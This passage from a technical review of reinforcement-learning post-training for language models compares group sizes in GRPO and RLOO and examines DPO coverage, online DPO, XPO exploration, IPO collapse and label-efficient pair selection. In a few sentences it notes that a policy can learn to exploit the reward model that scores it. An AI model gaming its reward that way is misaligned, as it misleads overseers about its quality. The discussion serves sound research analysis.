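| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO-Math | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 2.1 and 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-Math | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 3.6 and 17.7 |

The paper reports that $N=2$ kept 98.1% of the performance of $N=16$ with 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time. The 98.1% includes performance the models already had before training. $N=2$ achieved between 85% and 103% of the improvement that $N=16$ gained from training, depending on the model and problems. It scored lower than $N=16$ in four of the five comparisons, usually by one or two points.

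Both settings made ten passes over the problems, so $N=2$ generated 150,000 responses and $N=16$ generated 1.2 million. Training with $N=2$ therefore achieved most of the improvement with an eighth of the responses. To show that two responses per prompt improve the model more than 16 do for the same total number of responses, the researchers would have to report the $N=16$ model's performance after its first 150,000 responses.

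The difference in learning rates also complicates the comparison. Every update used 512 responses, from 256 prompts at $N=2$ and 32 prompts at $N=16$. Wu and colleagues set the learning rate eight times as high for $N=2$ because its updates covered eight times as many prompts. If the right learning rate depends on the total number of responses instead, $N=16$ could also have used the higher rate and might have needed far fewer than its roughly 2,340 updates. Some of the saving could then come from the learning rate rather than from $N$.

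Stronger evidence for $N=2$ comes from a longer run on MATH, in which Wu and colleagues replaced pairs that gave no training signal with new samples. The resulting model scored higher than one from an ordinary $N=16$ run and took less time to train. On geometry problems with images and on programming, $N=2$ performed about as well as $N=16$ and trained faster.

The usual objection to small groups is that they will miss rare correct answers. Wu and colleagues reply that sampling two responses to a problem on eight separate occasions is at least as likely to find a correct answer as sampling 16 at once, provided that the policy doesn't get worse in between. This is true when the total number of responses is the same, but their main experiment sampled only 20 responses per problem at $N=2$ and 160 at $N=16$. If the success rate stayed at 1%, 20 responses would include a correct answer 18% of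 the time and 160 would do so 80% of the time. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the five tests, the DeepSeek model trained at $N=2$ solved 46.8% of problems at least once in 32 tries, compared with 56.4% for the one trained at $N=16$. But the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on MATH did better at $N=2$, and with so few test problems neither result is firm.

### Larger budgets favour larger groups

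Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, seem to contradict this. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters on maths problems with 4, 8, 16 and 32 responses per prompt, and found that $N=32$ gave the lowest error for a given number of unique problems. However, a run at $N=32$ generates eight times as many responses per problem as one at $N=4$, so the model had much more data to learn from. When Tan and colleagues plotted the same runs against computation, no single $N$ was best, and the best $N$ increased with the compute budget.

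Counting unique problems makes sense only if problems are scarce and the developer can't use them again. In the same study, Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training data fixed and repeated smaller sets of problems. Up to 25 repetitions did no noticeable harm, but 100 caused overfitting. A developer could therefore train on each problem eight times with four responses each time, instead of once with 32, although the study does not compare these options directly.

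The most thorough study of the effect of the budget is *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which used about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours. The total number of responses is the product of problems per update, responses per problem and number of updates, and the study searched for the best way to divide a given total among the three. Its main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on an easy set of problems, with initial success rates of 30% to 60%, and on a hard set, where the model had solved each problem at most once in 16 attempts. They tried from 8 to 2,048 responses per problem.

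The best $N$ rose with the total budget and then levelled off. With 32 easy problems per update, training with small groups improved quickly and then stalled. $N=512$ was best at the highest budgets, and larger groups brought no improvement. On the hard set, the best $N$ levelled off earlier, and $N=512$ gave worse final results than smaller groups. The general pattern also appeared with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, though the best values of $N$ differed.

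Part of this rise may come from larger updates. With 32 problems per update, $N=8$ gives 256 responses and $N=512$ gives 16,384, so the larger groups also averaged out more noise in each step. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison with the number of responses per update fixed. On easy problems, the best split still shifted towards fewer problems with more responses each as the number of updates grew. On hard problems, the best $N$ varied without a clear trend.

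Silent groups cannot explain the early part of the easy-set results, because at a success rate of 30% only about 6% of groups of eight are silent. They may matter later. Once the policy solves a problem 95% of the time, 66% of groups of eight are silent, compared with 4% of groups of 64, so only large groups regularly contain an incorrect response to learn from. This would fit the study's finding that, on the easy set, getting all four responses right required a larger $N$ than getting at least one of four right. The order was reversed on the hard set, where the difficulty was finding a rare correct answer.

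Cheng and colleagues emphasise interference, in which training on some problems undoes progress on others. For a single problem, their theory favours more updates over larger groups. In the experiments with many problems, larger groups produced more even progress. With the same computation, runs at $N=8$ left more problems almost unsolved than runs at $N=128$, even among problems that the model could often solve at the start. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best $N$ levelled off at 256, and $N=512$ led to overfitting.

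Cheng and colleagues also cite BroRL, a 2025 study in which more responses per prompt restarted progress after longer training had stopped helping. This agrees with their own curves, where small groups plateau first. These results do not test $N=2$, because the smallest group in their main search had eight responses.

### Equal totals at eight and sixteen

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower range of $N$ in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, holding the total number of responses per update fixed in each comparison. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct with GRPO on 4,853 maths problems and measured its accuracy on two years of the AIME competition. At 1,024 responses per update, they compared 128 prompts with eight responses each against 64 prompts with 16 each. At 2,048, they doubled the number of prompts in both designs. Within each comparison, accuracy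 improved at about the same rate per response under both designs.

They conclude that the relevant batch size in GRPO is the total number of responses, not the number of prompts. At $N=8$, they varied the number of prompts per update from 64 to 4,096 and scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. The learning curves stayed close together up to 1,024 prompts, or 8,192 responses, and then separated. These findings are the reason to doubt the eightfold difference in learning rate between $N=2$ and $N=16$ in the comparison where every update had 512 responses.

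This test reduced any disadvantage of the smaller group size. Li and colleagues removed problems that the model always or never solved and favoured those with success rates near 50%, where the responses in a group of eight are almost never all correct or all wrong. They also counted only the responses that remained after filtering. At a success rate of 20%, 17% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong, compared with 3% of groups of 16, and a count of all generated responses would include these discarded groups. The comparison covers about 123,000 responses, whereas Cheng and colleagues measure their budgets in millions, so it does not test whether larger groups perform better late in training.

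Li and colleagues also explain why an update with more responses can save time on the same hardware. Processors read the model's weights from memory to generate each token, and responses generated together can share that read. In a separate run with PPO, quadrupling the batch size made generation 2.29 times as fast. That run used one response per prompt, so the speedup came from generating more responses at once, not from a larger $N$. A developer can get the same benefit by adding prompts.

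Faster generation shortens training only if the model does not need too many extra responses to learn the same amount. In the GRPO runs, larger batches with adjusted learning rates cut the time needed to reach a given accuracy by up to 29%. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch size without adjusting the learning rate, the model needed 67% more responses and training took longer overall, even though generation was faster.

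### What each comparison held fixed

*Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a result from a different kind of task, in which Qwen3-8B searches for information over many steps. The method ranks positions within responses instead of using GRPO's advantages. Accuracy rose quickly from one response per prompt and levelled off near eight. All runs had the same number of updates, so the run with 16 responses per prompt generated 16 times as many responses as the run with one. The paper attributes the improvement entirely to a better contrast, but the extra data could also have produced it.

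| Study | Responses per prompt | Held fixed | Total generation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 2 and 16 | Passes over the problems, responses per update | 8 times as much at 16 | 2 is slightly behind in most tests |
| Tan and colleagues, by problem | 4 to 32 | Unique problems | 8 times as much at 32 | 32 is best |
| Tan and colleagues, by computation | 4 to 32 | Training computation | Similar | The best number rises with the budget |
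| Cheng and colleagues | 8 to 2,048 | Total responses | Equal | The best number rises, then levels off |
| Li and colleagues | 8 and 16 | Responses per update, total retained responses | Almost equal | No clear difference |
| *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* | 1 to 16 | Updates | 16 times as much at 16 | Improvement levels off near 8 |

Most of the disagreement disappears once we account for how many responses each run generates. Large groups look best when runs are compared by number of problems or updates, because that comparison ignores the extra responses. $N=2$ looks very efficient when the run with the larger group continues far into diminishing returns. With the same total number of responses, $N=8$ and $N=16$ are hard to tell apart over short runs, as the variance formula predicts, and much larger groups do better once the policy has already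 trained on the same problems many times.

There is still no comparison of $N=2$ and $N=8$ that uses the same total generation, tunes the learning rate separately for each, and runs long enough for training with $N=2$ to stall. The variance formula predicts a clear disadvantage for $N=2$ unless prompts differ greatly from each other. The longer MATH run by Wu and colleagues suggests that replacing pairs that give no learning signal might remove much of that disadvantage.

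### Giving each prompt a different number

A single $N$ is unlikely to suit every prompt. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives an example in which two questions each get eight responses. The hard question gets no correct answers and contributes nothing to training, while the easy one gets more responses than it needs. The paper proposes adapting the number of responses to the question. Knapsack RL, a 2025 method that Cheng and colleagues mention as an alternative to uniform sampling, also does this.

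Bay and Yearick calculate how many responses a prompt would need. They ask when a group's average GRPO update reaches a given fraction of its large-group limit. At a success rate of $p$, reaching a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ takes roughly

$$N\approx\frac{1}{8\,\varepsilon\,p(1-p)}$$

responses. For 95% of the limit, the exact numbers are 11 at $p=0.5$, 36 at $p=0.1$ and 69 at $p=0.05$. At $N=8$, a prompt with a 50% success rate already gets 93% of its limit, but one with a 5% success rate gets only 54%.

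This target makes sense only for a developer who wants the weighting that GRPO has in very large groups. RLOO's average update is the same at every $N$, so by this standard two responses would be enough for any prompt. A developer who wants hard problems to count for more could also give the updates from those problems a larger weight, although that would amplify the noise too.

Another approach is to generate responses one at a time and stop when the group contains both a correct and an incorrect one. This takes three responses on average at $p=0.5$, about 20 at $p=0.05$ and 100 at $p=0.01$. At $p=0.5$, it yields 333 informative groups per 1,000 responses, compared with 124 for a uniform $N=8$. At $p=0.05$, the difference is only 50 to 42. Most of the saving therefore comes from stopping early on prompts of medium difficulty. Every prompt would eventually produce an informative group, so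 hard prompts would also have more weight in training than under a uniform $N$. The large batches that make generation fast are also harder to arrange when the decision to generate another response depends on the previous ones.

Cheng and colleagues' results on hard problems suggest that difficult prompts should not simply be given more responses. The researchers attribute the lower best $N$ on the hard set to large groups spending much of the budget on problems that remain unsolved, while smaller groups allow more updates on problems where the model can make progress. In a test on problems that the model had failed in all 128 initial attempts, larger groups found more correct answers but reduced the average reward. An adaptive method therefore has to distinguish a problem that the policy solves once in 50 attempts from one that it never solves, which is still difficult after 20 failures.

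### Scores from a preference-trained reward model

The GRPO comparisons by Wu, Tan, Cheng, Li and their colleagues all use rewards for correct answers, mostly in mathematics, so they don't show how many responses are best when the reward comes from a model trained on preferences. Wu and colleagues leave continuous rewards to future work. The formulas for RLOO and GRPO still apply to such rewards, but three of their consequences change.

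Exact ties almost disappear, and so do silent groups. This removes one argument for larger groups, but dividing by $\sigma$ creates a new problem. With two responses, the GRPO advantages are $+1$ and $-1$ however small the difference in score. A pair with scores of 1.50 and 1.49 then has the same weight as one with scores of 2.0 and −1.0, even though the Bradley–Terry probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred is 50.2% for the first pair and 95% for the second. Two equally good answers would tie under a correctness check and have no effect on the update, but a reward model usually scores them slightly differently, so GRPO trains on an almost random preference at full weight. RLOO avoids this at $N=2$ because its advantages are $\pm0.01$ for the close pair and $\pm3$ for the other. In a larger GRPO group, two close scores get nearly the same advantage as long as other responses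 are clearly better or worse.

Large groups can also strengthen the effect of a badly overrated response. If one response scores far above all the others, its GRPO advantage approaches $\sqrt{N-1}$, which is 1 at $N=2$, 2.6 at $N=8$ and 3.9 at $N=16$. A correct answer among 15 wrong ones gets the same large advantage, which is desirable when a program has verified the answer, but when the high score is a reward model's error, the policy learns the error faster. RLOO does not cap the advantage, so one very large error can dominate an update at any group size.

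The finding that two responses can nearly match 16 therefore does not transfer directly to preference training. Testing it there would require training the policy against one reward model at several group sizes, with equal total generation. People or an independent judge would then have to rate the results, because the policy's score under the training reward model could rise while its answers got worse.

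## Where the candidates come from

In most of the experiments described so far, all $N$ candidates for a prompt come from one model. Choosing a better model can improve the candidates more than raising $N$ does. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten responses is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the model's mean. A second model with the same spread and a mean one standard deviation higher reaches about the same average score with the better of two responses. On problems with right and wrong answers, a model that succeeds 20% of the time has a 36% chance of at least one correct answer in two attempts, while a model that succeeds 1% of the time needs 44 attempts for the same chance.

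### When the best response never appears

Suppose A, B and C are the only possible answers about the sky, with scores of 2, 1 and −1, and the model that generated the dataset's responses produces only B and C. With unlimited labels, a developer learns that B beats C 88% of the time but learns nothing about A. Generating 200 candidates per prompt only produces more copies of B and C. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta=1$, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy makes B 7.4 times as likely as C, whatever probability it gives A. The best policy gives A a probability of 71%. If A's score were −5 instead, the best policy would give it 0.2%, but the labels would be the same.

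Kim and colleagues prove that DPO receives no training signal about a response that never appears in the data. If responses share no parameters, training multiplies the probability of every unseen response by the same factor, regardless of quality. Song, Swamy and colleagues (*The Importance of Online Data*, 2024) simulated this case with 500 responses, half of which never appeared in the 10,000 labelled pairs. DPO made the unseen half more likely on average, although the data contained no information about their quality.

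A language model can do better, because what it learns about one response carries over to similar ones. In another simulation, Song and colleagues described each of 100 responses by 16 numerical features and made the true score a weighted sum of them. They labelled 10,000 pairs drawn from 50 of the responses, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model still made the best response more likely, and made the preferred responses in the data less likely. This worked because the 50 labelled responses varied in all 16 features. If all 50 had had the same value for one feature, neither method could have learned its weight from any number of labels.

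### How much coverage each method needs

Coverage describes how well the data-generating model $\mu$ represents the responses that a policy would produce. The model covers a policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ if, for every prompt and response,

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\le C.$$

If $\mu$ gives A a probability of 1% and a good policy gives it 99%, $C$ is at least 99. Global coverage requires a single finite $C$ for all possible policies. One of those policies always gives the rarest response, so $C$ must be at least one divided by the smallest probability in $\mu$. Local coverage requires a finite $C$ only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

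Song and colleagues assume that the reference model generated the data. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of the learned scores on its responses. They prove that the expected score minus the KL penalty falls short of its best possible value by at most

$$\text{DPO: } O\big(C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),\qquad \text{reward model and reinforcement learning: } O\big(C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

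The local constant is never larger than the global one. If $C$ is ten times as large, the squared error has to be 100 times smaller to give the same guarantee.

Reinforcement learning needs only local coverage because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most $2R/\beta$. DPO compares the policy with the reference only on the labelled responses. Suppose the reference produces only B and C, and the DPO policy's implicit scores for both are too low by 0.1. The loss does not change, but at $\beta=0.1$ the policy gives 63% of the probability to responses that the reference never produces, so the KL divergence is infinite. Song and colleagues prove that both DPO and IPO can fail this way.

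Real language models give almost every response some probability, so the divergence is usually very large rather than infinite. The local constant can also be very large, because a policy with a modest KL divergence can still make a rare response vastly more likely. The theorem therefore helps explain why reinforcement learning strays less, but it can't predict how many labels either method needs.

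It also does not mean that reinforcement learning will find A. The guarantee compares the trained policy with the best policy under the KL penalty, which never produces A if the reference policy never does. This kind of reinforcement learning uses new samples but no new preference labels, so it is better at avoiding unseen bad responses than at discovering unseen good ones.

Song and colleagues proposed hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) to control the drift. It adds a KL penalty, measured on fresh, unlabelled responses, to the DPO loss. This requires extra generation but no reward model or new labels. On Reddit summaries, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 44.4% to 50.5% with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The KL divergence fell from 44.9 to 27.1 for the smaller model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for the larger. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct,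 HyPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% before training. Its win rate on summaries was still below published results for PPO, which suggests that drift explains only part of DPO's disadvantage. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better.

### Fixed datasets, fresh samples and several models

A fixed dataset lets developers reuse labels and can contain responses from people or stronger models, but it may have few examples of the mistakes that the current policy makes. On-policy candidates, which the current policy generates, show those mistakes but need new labels. In online DPO, the current policy generates responses, a judge labels them, DPO trains the policy on the labels, and the updated policy generates the next responses. Iterative DPO does the same with a large batch of pairs in each round.

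Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, changed the source while always generating two responses per prompt. They trained for three rounds on each of two sets of prompts, and a reward model labelled the pairs. The table gives the share of test comparisons that the final policy won against the reference model:

| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
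|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference model | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| A mixture designed by Shi and colleagues | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Replacing the reference model's responses with on-policy ones raised the win rate by about five points without increasing $N$. The designed mixture added another 2.4 points on Safe-RLHF and 0.9 on Iterative-Prompt, but the 0.9-point gain is smaller than the variation between runs. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and evaluated the final responses, so the test would not detect a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model.

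Drawing candidates from several models gives broader coverage. If half the candidates come from each of two models, every response has at least half the probability that either model alone would give it. The combined coverage constant is then at most twice that of the better model, even if the developer doesn't know which model is better. But responses from different models also differ in style, and DPO may learn the style instead of the quality, which would fit Huang and Goyal's results. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* combines responses from public datasets and Mistral models but does not compare the combination with a single source.

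### How the choice of pairs affects the speed of training

The mixture designed by Shi and colleagues comes from an analysis of how quickly DPO corrects its errors. When the policy's implicit margin for a pair is close to the true margin $m$, the correction is proportional to the error multiplied by the slope of the logistic function at $m$. Wide margins have a small slope, so DPO corrects them more slowly. To correct all pairs at the same rate, a developer can sample each pair in proportion to one over the slope:

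$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(m)}=2+e^{m}+e^{-m}.$$

The constant 2 comes from pairs drawn uniformly, and the other two terms come from pairs in which the sampler favours high scores for one response and low scores for the other. Developers don't know the true scores, so the practical version uses the policy's implicit scores.

With true scores between 0 and 1 and a suitable learning rate, Shi and colleagues prove these limits on the error in any margin after $T$ updates:

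| Updates | Uniform pairs, $0.588^T$ | Mixture based on implicit scores, $0.611^{2^T-1}$ | Mixture based on true scores, $0.5^{2^T-1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000000005 |

Uniform sampling would need 29 updates to guarantee the error that the practical mixture guarantees after five. Shi and colleagues also give a three-response example in which uniform sampling cannot achieve this kind of acceleration.

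The improvement depends on nearly perfect cancellation. Since the scores differ by at most 1, the mixture based on true scores samples the widest-margin pairs only 27% more often than tied pairs. The theorem also assumes that each response has its own parameter and that every update uses the exact average gradient, which would take unlimited labels to calculate. The theorem therefore concerns the number of updates, not the number of labels. With noisy gradients, Shi and colleagues guarantee only that the error falls to a multiple of the noise. The language-model results above are better evidence that the sampler is useful, and they show a much smaller benefit.

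### The quality of the chosen response and the contrast with the rejected one

A better source can improve the chosen response, widen its contrast with the rejected one, or both. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* separates these effects. The researchers started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already learned from demonstrations. For each prompt, a reward model sorted five existing responses into quality levels from best to worst. With 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs, were:

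| Chosen response, always paired with the worst | Win rate | Rejected response, always paired with the best | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25.8% | High | 33.6% |
| Medium | 26.7% | Medium | 34.2% |
| High | 30.9% | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | 36.5% | Worst | 36.5% |

The model scored 12.7% before DPO. Improving the chosen response raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while making the rejected response worse raised it by 2.9. On 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, improving the chosen response raised the win rate from 15.2% to 20.9%, and changing the rejected response shifted it by less than two points.

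Improving the chosen response in these tests also widened the reward gap between it and the rejected response, so the researchers built further datasets to separate the two effects. When they kept the average gap almost constant, better chosen responses raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses identical raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

This seems to conflict with Xiao and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When the chosen response was two standard deviations above the mean, moving the rejected response from one standard deviation above the mean to the mean raised the win rate by 11.6 points. The sources of the responses may explain the difference. Xiao and colleagues' responses all came from the policy before training, so the policy could already produce the chosen ones and mainly had to learn which to favour. In *What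 Matters in Data for DPO?*, other models wrote many of the responses, and the policy could improve by imitating them. The narrowest gaps in that study may also have been wide enough already, since Xiao and colleagues found little benefit from widening the gap beyond about three standard deviations.

A further test supports the importance of imitation. The researchers kept the best responses as the chosen ones and drew new rejected responses from the current policy throughout training. This reached 37.6% on UltraFeedback, compared with 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. On Open Assistant 2, the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%. The two methods should be similar when $\beta$ is small, because every pair then has a weight close to one half. Lowering the probability of the policy's own samples with equal weight has no effect on average, which leaves only the increase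 in the probability of the chosen responses and a small KL penalty.

The conclusion that the chosen responses limit how good the policy can become holds only in a special case. As with best-of-$N$ data, DPO learns the score $\log(p_+/p_-)$ when the chosen and rejected responses are independent. At $\beta=1$, with rejected responses from the reference model, the best policy for the DPO loss therefore copies the distribution of the chosen responses. At $\beta=0.1$ the score has ten times the weight, so the policy amplifies the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose there are two possible responses and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. If the better one makes up 73% of the chosen responses, the policy gives it a probability of more than 99.9%. DPO can therefore produce a policy that is better on average than the chosen responses, if they include some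 good ones.

On-policy data also helped less when the chosen responses were poor. The researchers made 10% or 20% of the data on-policy by using the model's own responses as the rejected ones. When the chosen responses were good, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with 10% on-policy data and to 39.2% with 20%. When they were poor, it rose only from 25.8% to 27.7% and 27.4%, respectively. Accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems followed the same pattern, but the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell by about two points when the chosen responses were good.

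### When the model rarely produces a good response

If the policy supplies both responses in a pair, online DPO can only choose among responses the policy already produces. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, scored 1 and 0, and the reference gives the better one a probability of 1 in 22,000. At $\beta=0.05$, the best policy would give the better response a probability above 99.99%, because the score difference multiplies its odds by $e^{20}$. But a developer who samples from the reference would need about 22,000 responses on average to see it once. Until then, every pair contains two copies of the worse response, so the labels provide no training signal.

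Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can make online DPO extremely slow. They construct a case with two responses and one label per round in which, with a fixed positive probability, every policy stays at least 1/8 below the best value of the objective for

$$\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. This is about 260 rounds at $\beta=0.02$ and 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$. At $\beta=0.05$ it is only six, so the theorem is a serious warning only when $\beta$ is small compared with the range of scores. The same failure affects offline DPO, and sampling from the updated policy doesn't prevent it.

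Their method, XPO, deliberately looks for responses that the reference seldom produces. In each round, the current policy generates one response and the reference model generates another, $\tilde y_i$. After a judge labels the pair, the next policy minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}^{(i)}+\alpha\sum_i\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_i\mid x_i),$$

where the sums cover all rounds so far and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added term. The term lowers the probability of the reference model's typical responses, which leaves more for unusual ones. Acting as an exploration bonus, it makes the policy try responses that nobody has yet judged.

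The bonus also amounts to optimism about the unknown scores. Since $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=r-\beta\log Z$, lowering the average log probability of the reference model's responses favours scores under which the best policy improves most on the reference. The DPO loss outweighs a small bonus when the existing labels rule out a high score for an unusual response. Otherwise, the policy samples the response, which is then labelled.

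Xie and colleagues prove that XPO reaches a nearly optimal policy without the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$, even when the initial model covers good responses poorly. The guarantee requires conditions that make exploration possible. If the developer could learn nothing about other responses from a label on one, they would have to try them all, with or without a bonus. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other forms of DPO with significantly fewer labels. However, unusual responses can be nonsense rather than new solutions, and labelling nonsense increases the number of labels that exploration needs.

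A developer who has access to a better model can add its responses, as Tsai and colleagues did with GPT-4o. This cannot help on problems that no available model can solve.

### What happens over repeated rounds

The mix of opponents can even change which response IPO makes most probable. Suppose people prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 95% of the time. A beats both of the others, but if all three are equally common as opponents, B has the higher average win rate, 63% against 55%. IPO then gives B the highest probability if the reference model gives all three the same probability. If C makes up only 10% of the opponents and A and B 45% each, A has the higher average win rate, 53% against 52%, and IPO makes A the most probable. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that no fixed mix of opponents always gives the highest probability to a response that beats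 all the others, but that a suitable mix exists for each set of preferences. In the proof, that mix contains more of the preferred responses, which a good model tends to produce.

When training is repeated in rounds, each policy generates the data for the next round, and some developers also replace the reference with the latest policy. Kim and colleagues' version of online DPO does this in every round. If preferences follow Bradley–Terry and training is exact, each round multiplies a response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ before rescaling, so $t$ rounds produce the same policy as one round with a penalty of $\beta/t$. With the four answers about the sky and $\beta=1$, A's probability is 49% after one round, 66% after two and 99% after ten. After ten rounds, eight candidates are nearly always eight copies of A, so raising $N$ adds almost nothing new to compare.

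The 2026 analysis proves that IPO collapses in a similar way when preferences form a sufficiently consistent ranking. If the reference always moves to the latest policy, all the probability eventually goes to the top response. Keeping part of the original reference prevents complete collapse, but the policy still becomes highly concentrated if $\beta$ is small or most of the data is on-policy. Starting with a more diverse reference does not remove this tendency.

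When preferences form a cycle, the policy can instead oscillate. In the earlier cycle of 75% preferences, IPO oscillates at any $\beta$ below about 0.14 when the reference is fixed and uniform and all the data is on-policy. If half the data comes from a fixed source that produces the three responses equally often, the threshold falls to about 0.07, so training at $\beta=0.1$ becomes stable near the balanced policy.

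The researchers also simulated 3,000 rounds on preferences derived from human ratings in the HelpSteer dataset. They used 118 sets of four responses with cyclic preferences and 4,924 with consistent rankings. Oscillation in the cyclic sets and concentration in the consistent ones both increased as the researchers weakened the penalty, used more on-policy data or moved the reference further towards the latest policy. The simulations updated four probabilities directly and did not train a language model. Developers who run only a few rounds may stop long before either problem appears.

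## Choosing which prompts and candidates to label

Better sampling improves the responses, but someone still has to label them. At the prices used earlier, one human comparison costs \$1, as much as generating 500 short responses. It can therefore be worth generating many candidates for each prompt and asking a person to compare only two of them.

### Labelling two of many candidates

Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, propose choosing the two by how similar the candidates are to one another. Their method, AEPO, samples up to 128 responses to a prompt. A small embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity $u$ between two lists measures how alike the responses are. AEPO then selects the pair $a$, $b$ with the highest value of

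$$q(a)+q(b)-\lambda\,u(a,b),\qquad q(y)=\frac1N\sum_{y'\neq y}u(y,y').$$

The first two terms favour responses that resemble many of the others, and the last term favours a pair whose members differ. A judge compares the two selected responses, and DPO trains on the result.

Suppose the similarities among the four answers about the sky are 0.9 for A and D, 0.7 for A and B and for B and D, 0.45 for C and D, and 0.4 for the other two pairs. Then $q$ is 0.51 for D, 0.50 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.31 for C. AEPO selects A and D, which have nearly the same meaning, when $\lambda=0$, and A and C when $\lambda=1$. From the label on A and C, the model learns to avoid the false claim about the sea.

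Nobody has scored the responses at this point, so AEPO uses how typical a response is as an estimate of its quality. This works well in translation and summarisation, where good outputs resemble each other. If most candidates share a mistake, however, AEPO rates the responses that contain it more highly.

Jinnai and Honda tested AEPO on Mistral 7B with a fixed labelling budget of two responses per available prompt. The alternative was to label all $N$ candidates and train on the best and worst, which left enough budget for only a fraction $2/N$ of the prompts. The figures are win rates against the model before DPO, according to a reward model called Eurus:

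| Responses labelled | Share of prompts used | AlpacaFarm | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random candidates | All | 57.1% | 61.5% | 68.3% |
| All of 4 | 1/2 | 58.2% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| All of 8 | 1/4 | 58.0% | 63.0% | 64.2% |
| Two chosen by AEPO | All | 60.3% | 62.1% | 71.6% |

On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, ordinary DPO did best with four candidates. Its average reward fell at eight, and its win rate was only 52.9% with 128 candidates on 1/64 of the prompts. AEPO's results improved as the number of candidates grew. Ordinary DPO also did worse with eight candidates on the harmlessness prompts, but on the helpfulness prompts it got the best result with eight and beat AEPO.

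Ordinary DPO declines because it has fewer prompts to train on and, with eight candidates, discards six labelled responses per prompt. Training on more of the ranking would have been a stronger alternative. However, the budget favours large sets because it assumes that ranking eight responses takes only four times as much work as ranking two. By the earlier count, finding the best and worst of eight takes about ten comparisons, while a pair needs only one.

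AEPO's advantage is modest. When scored with PairRM, a second reward model, AEPO was 1.4 points ahead of random pairs on AlpacaFarm and 1.2 points behind them on helpfulness. Labelling all 128 candidates for every prompt, which takes 64 times as many labels, reached 67.3% on AlpacaFarm, and AEPO obtained about a third of that gain. Without its diversity term ($\lambda=0$), AEPO reached only 55.3%, below random choice. A reward model supplied all the labels, so the experiment does not show whether people find AEPO's pairs easier or harder to judge.

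Most of the cost of selection comes from generating responses. At 0.2 cents each, 128 responses cost about 26 cents, compared with 0.4 cents for two. If a human label costs \$1, AEPO raises the cost per prompt by a quarter, so it has to help more than labelling random pairs on a quarter more prompts would. If an AI label costs 1 cent, the money AEPO spends on one prompt would pay for random pairs on 19 prompts.

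### Selecting candidates after scoring them

Active multi-preference optimisation (AMPO) makes its selection later. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *AMPO*, start from a set of candidates that a reward model has already scored, and choose a few of them for a loss like the one in MPO, their earlier method. The highest-scoring response becomes the only chosen one. AMPO can pick the $k$ rejected responses in three ways. It can take the $k$ lowest scores, or it can sort the responses into $k$ clusters by meaning and take the lowest score in each. The third way, Opt-Select, looks for the set $S$ of $k$ responses that minimises

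$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\bar r-r_i}\,\min_{j\in S}\,\mathrm{distance}(i,j),$$

where $r_i$ is a response's reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward. Gupta and colleagues assume that making one response less likely also makes similar responses less likely. A few well-placed rejections can then suppress many bad answers, and the exponential gives low-scoring answers more weight.

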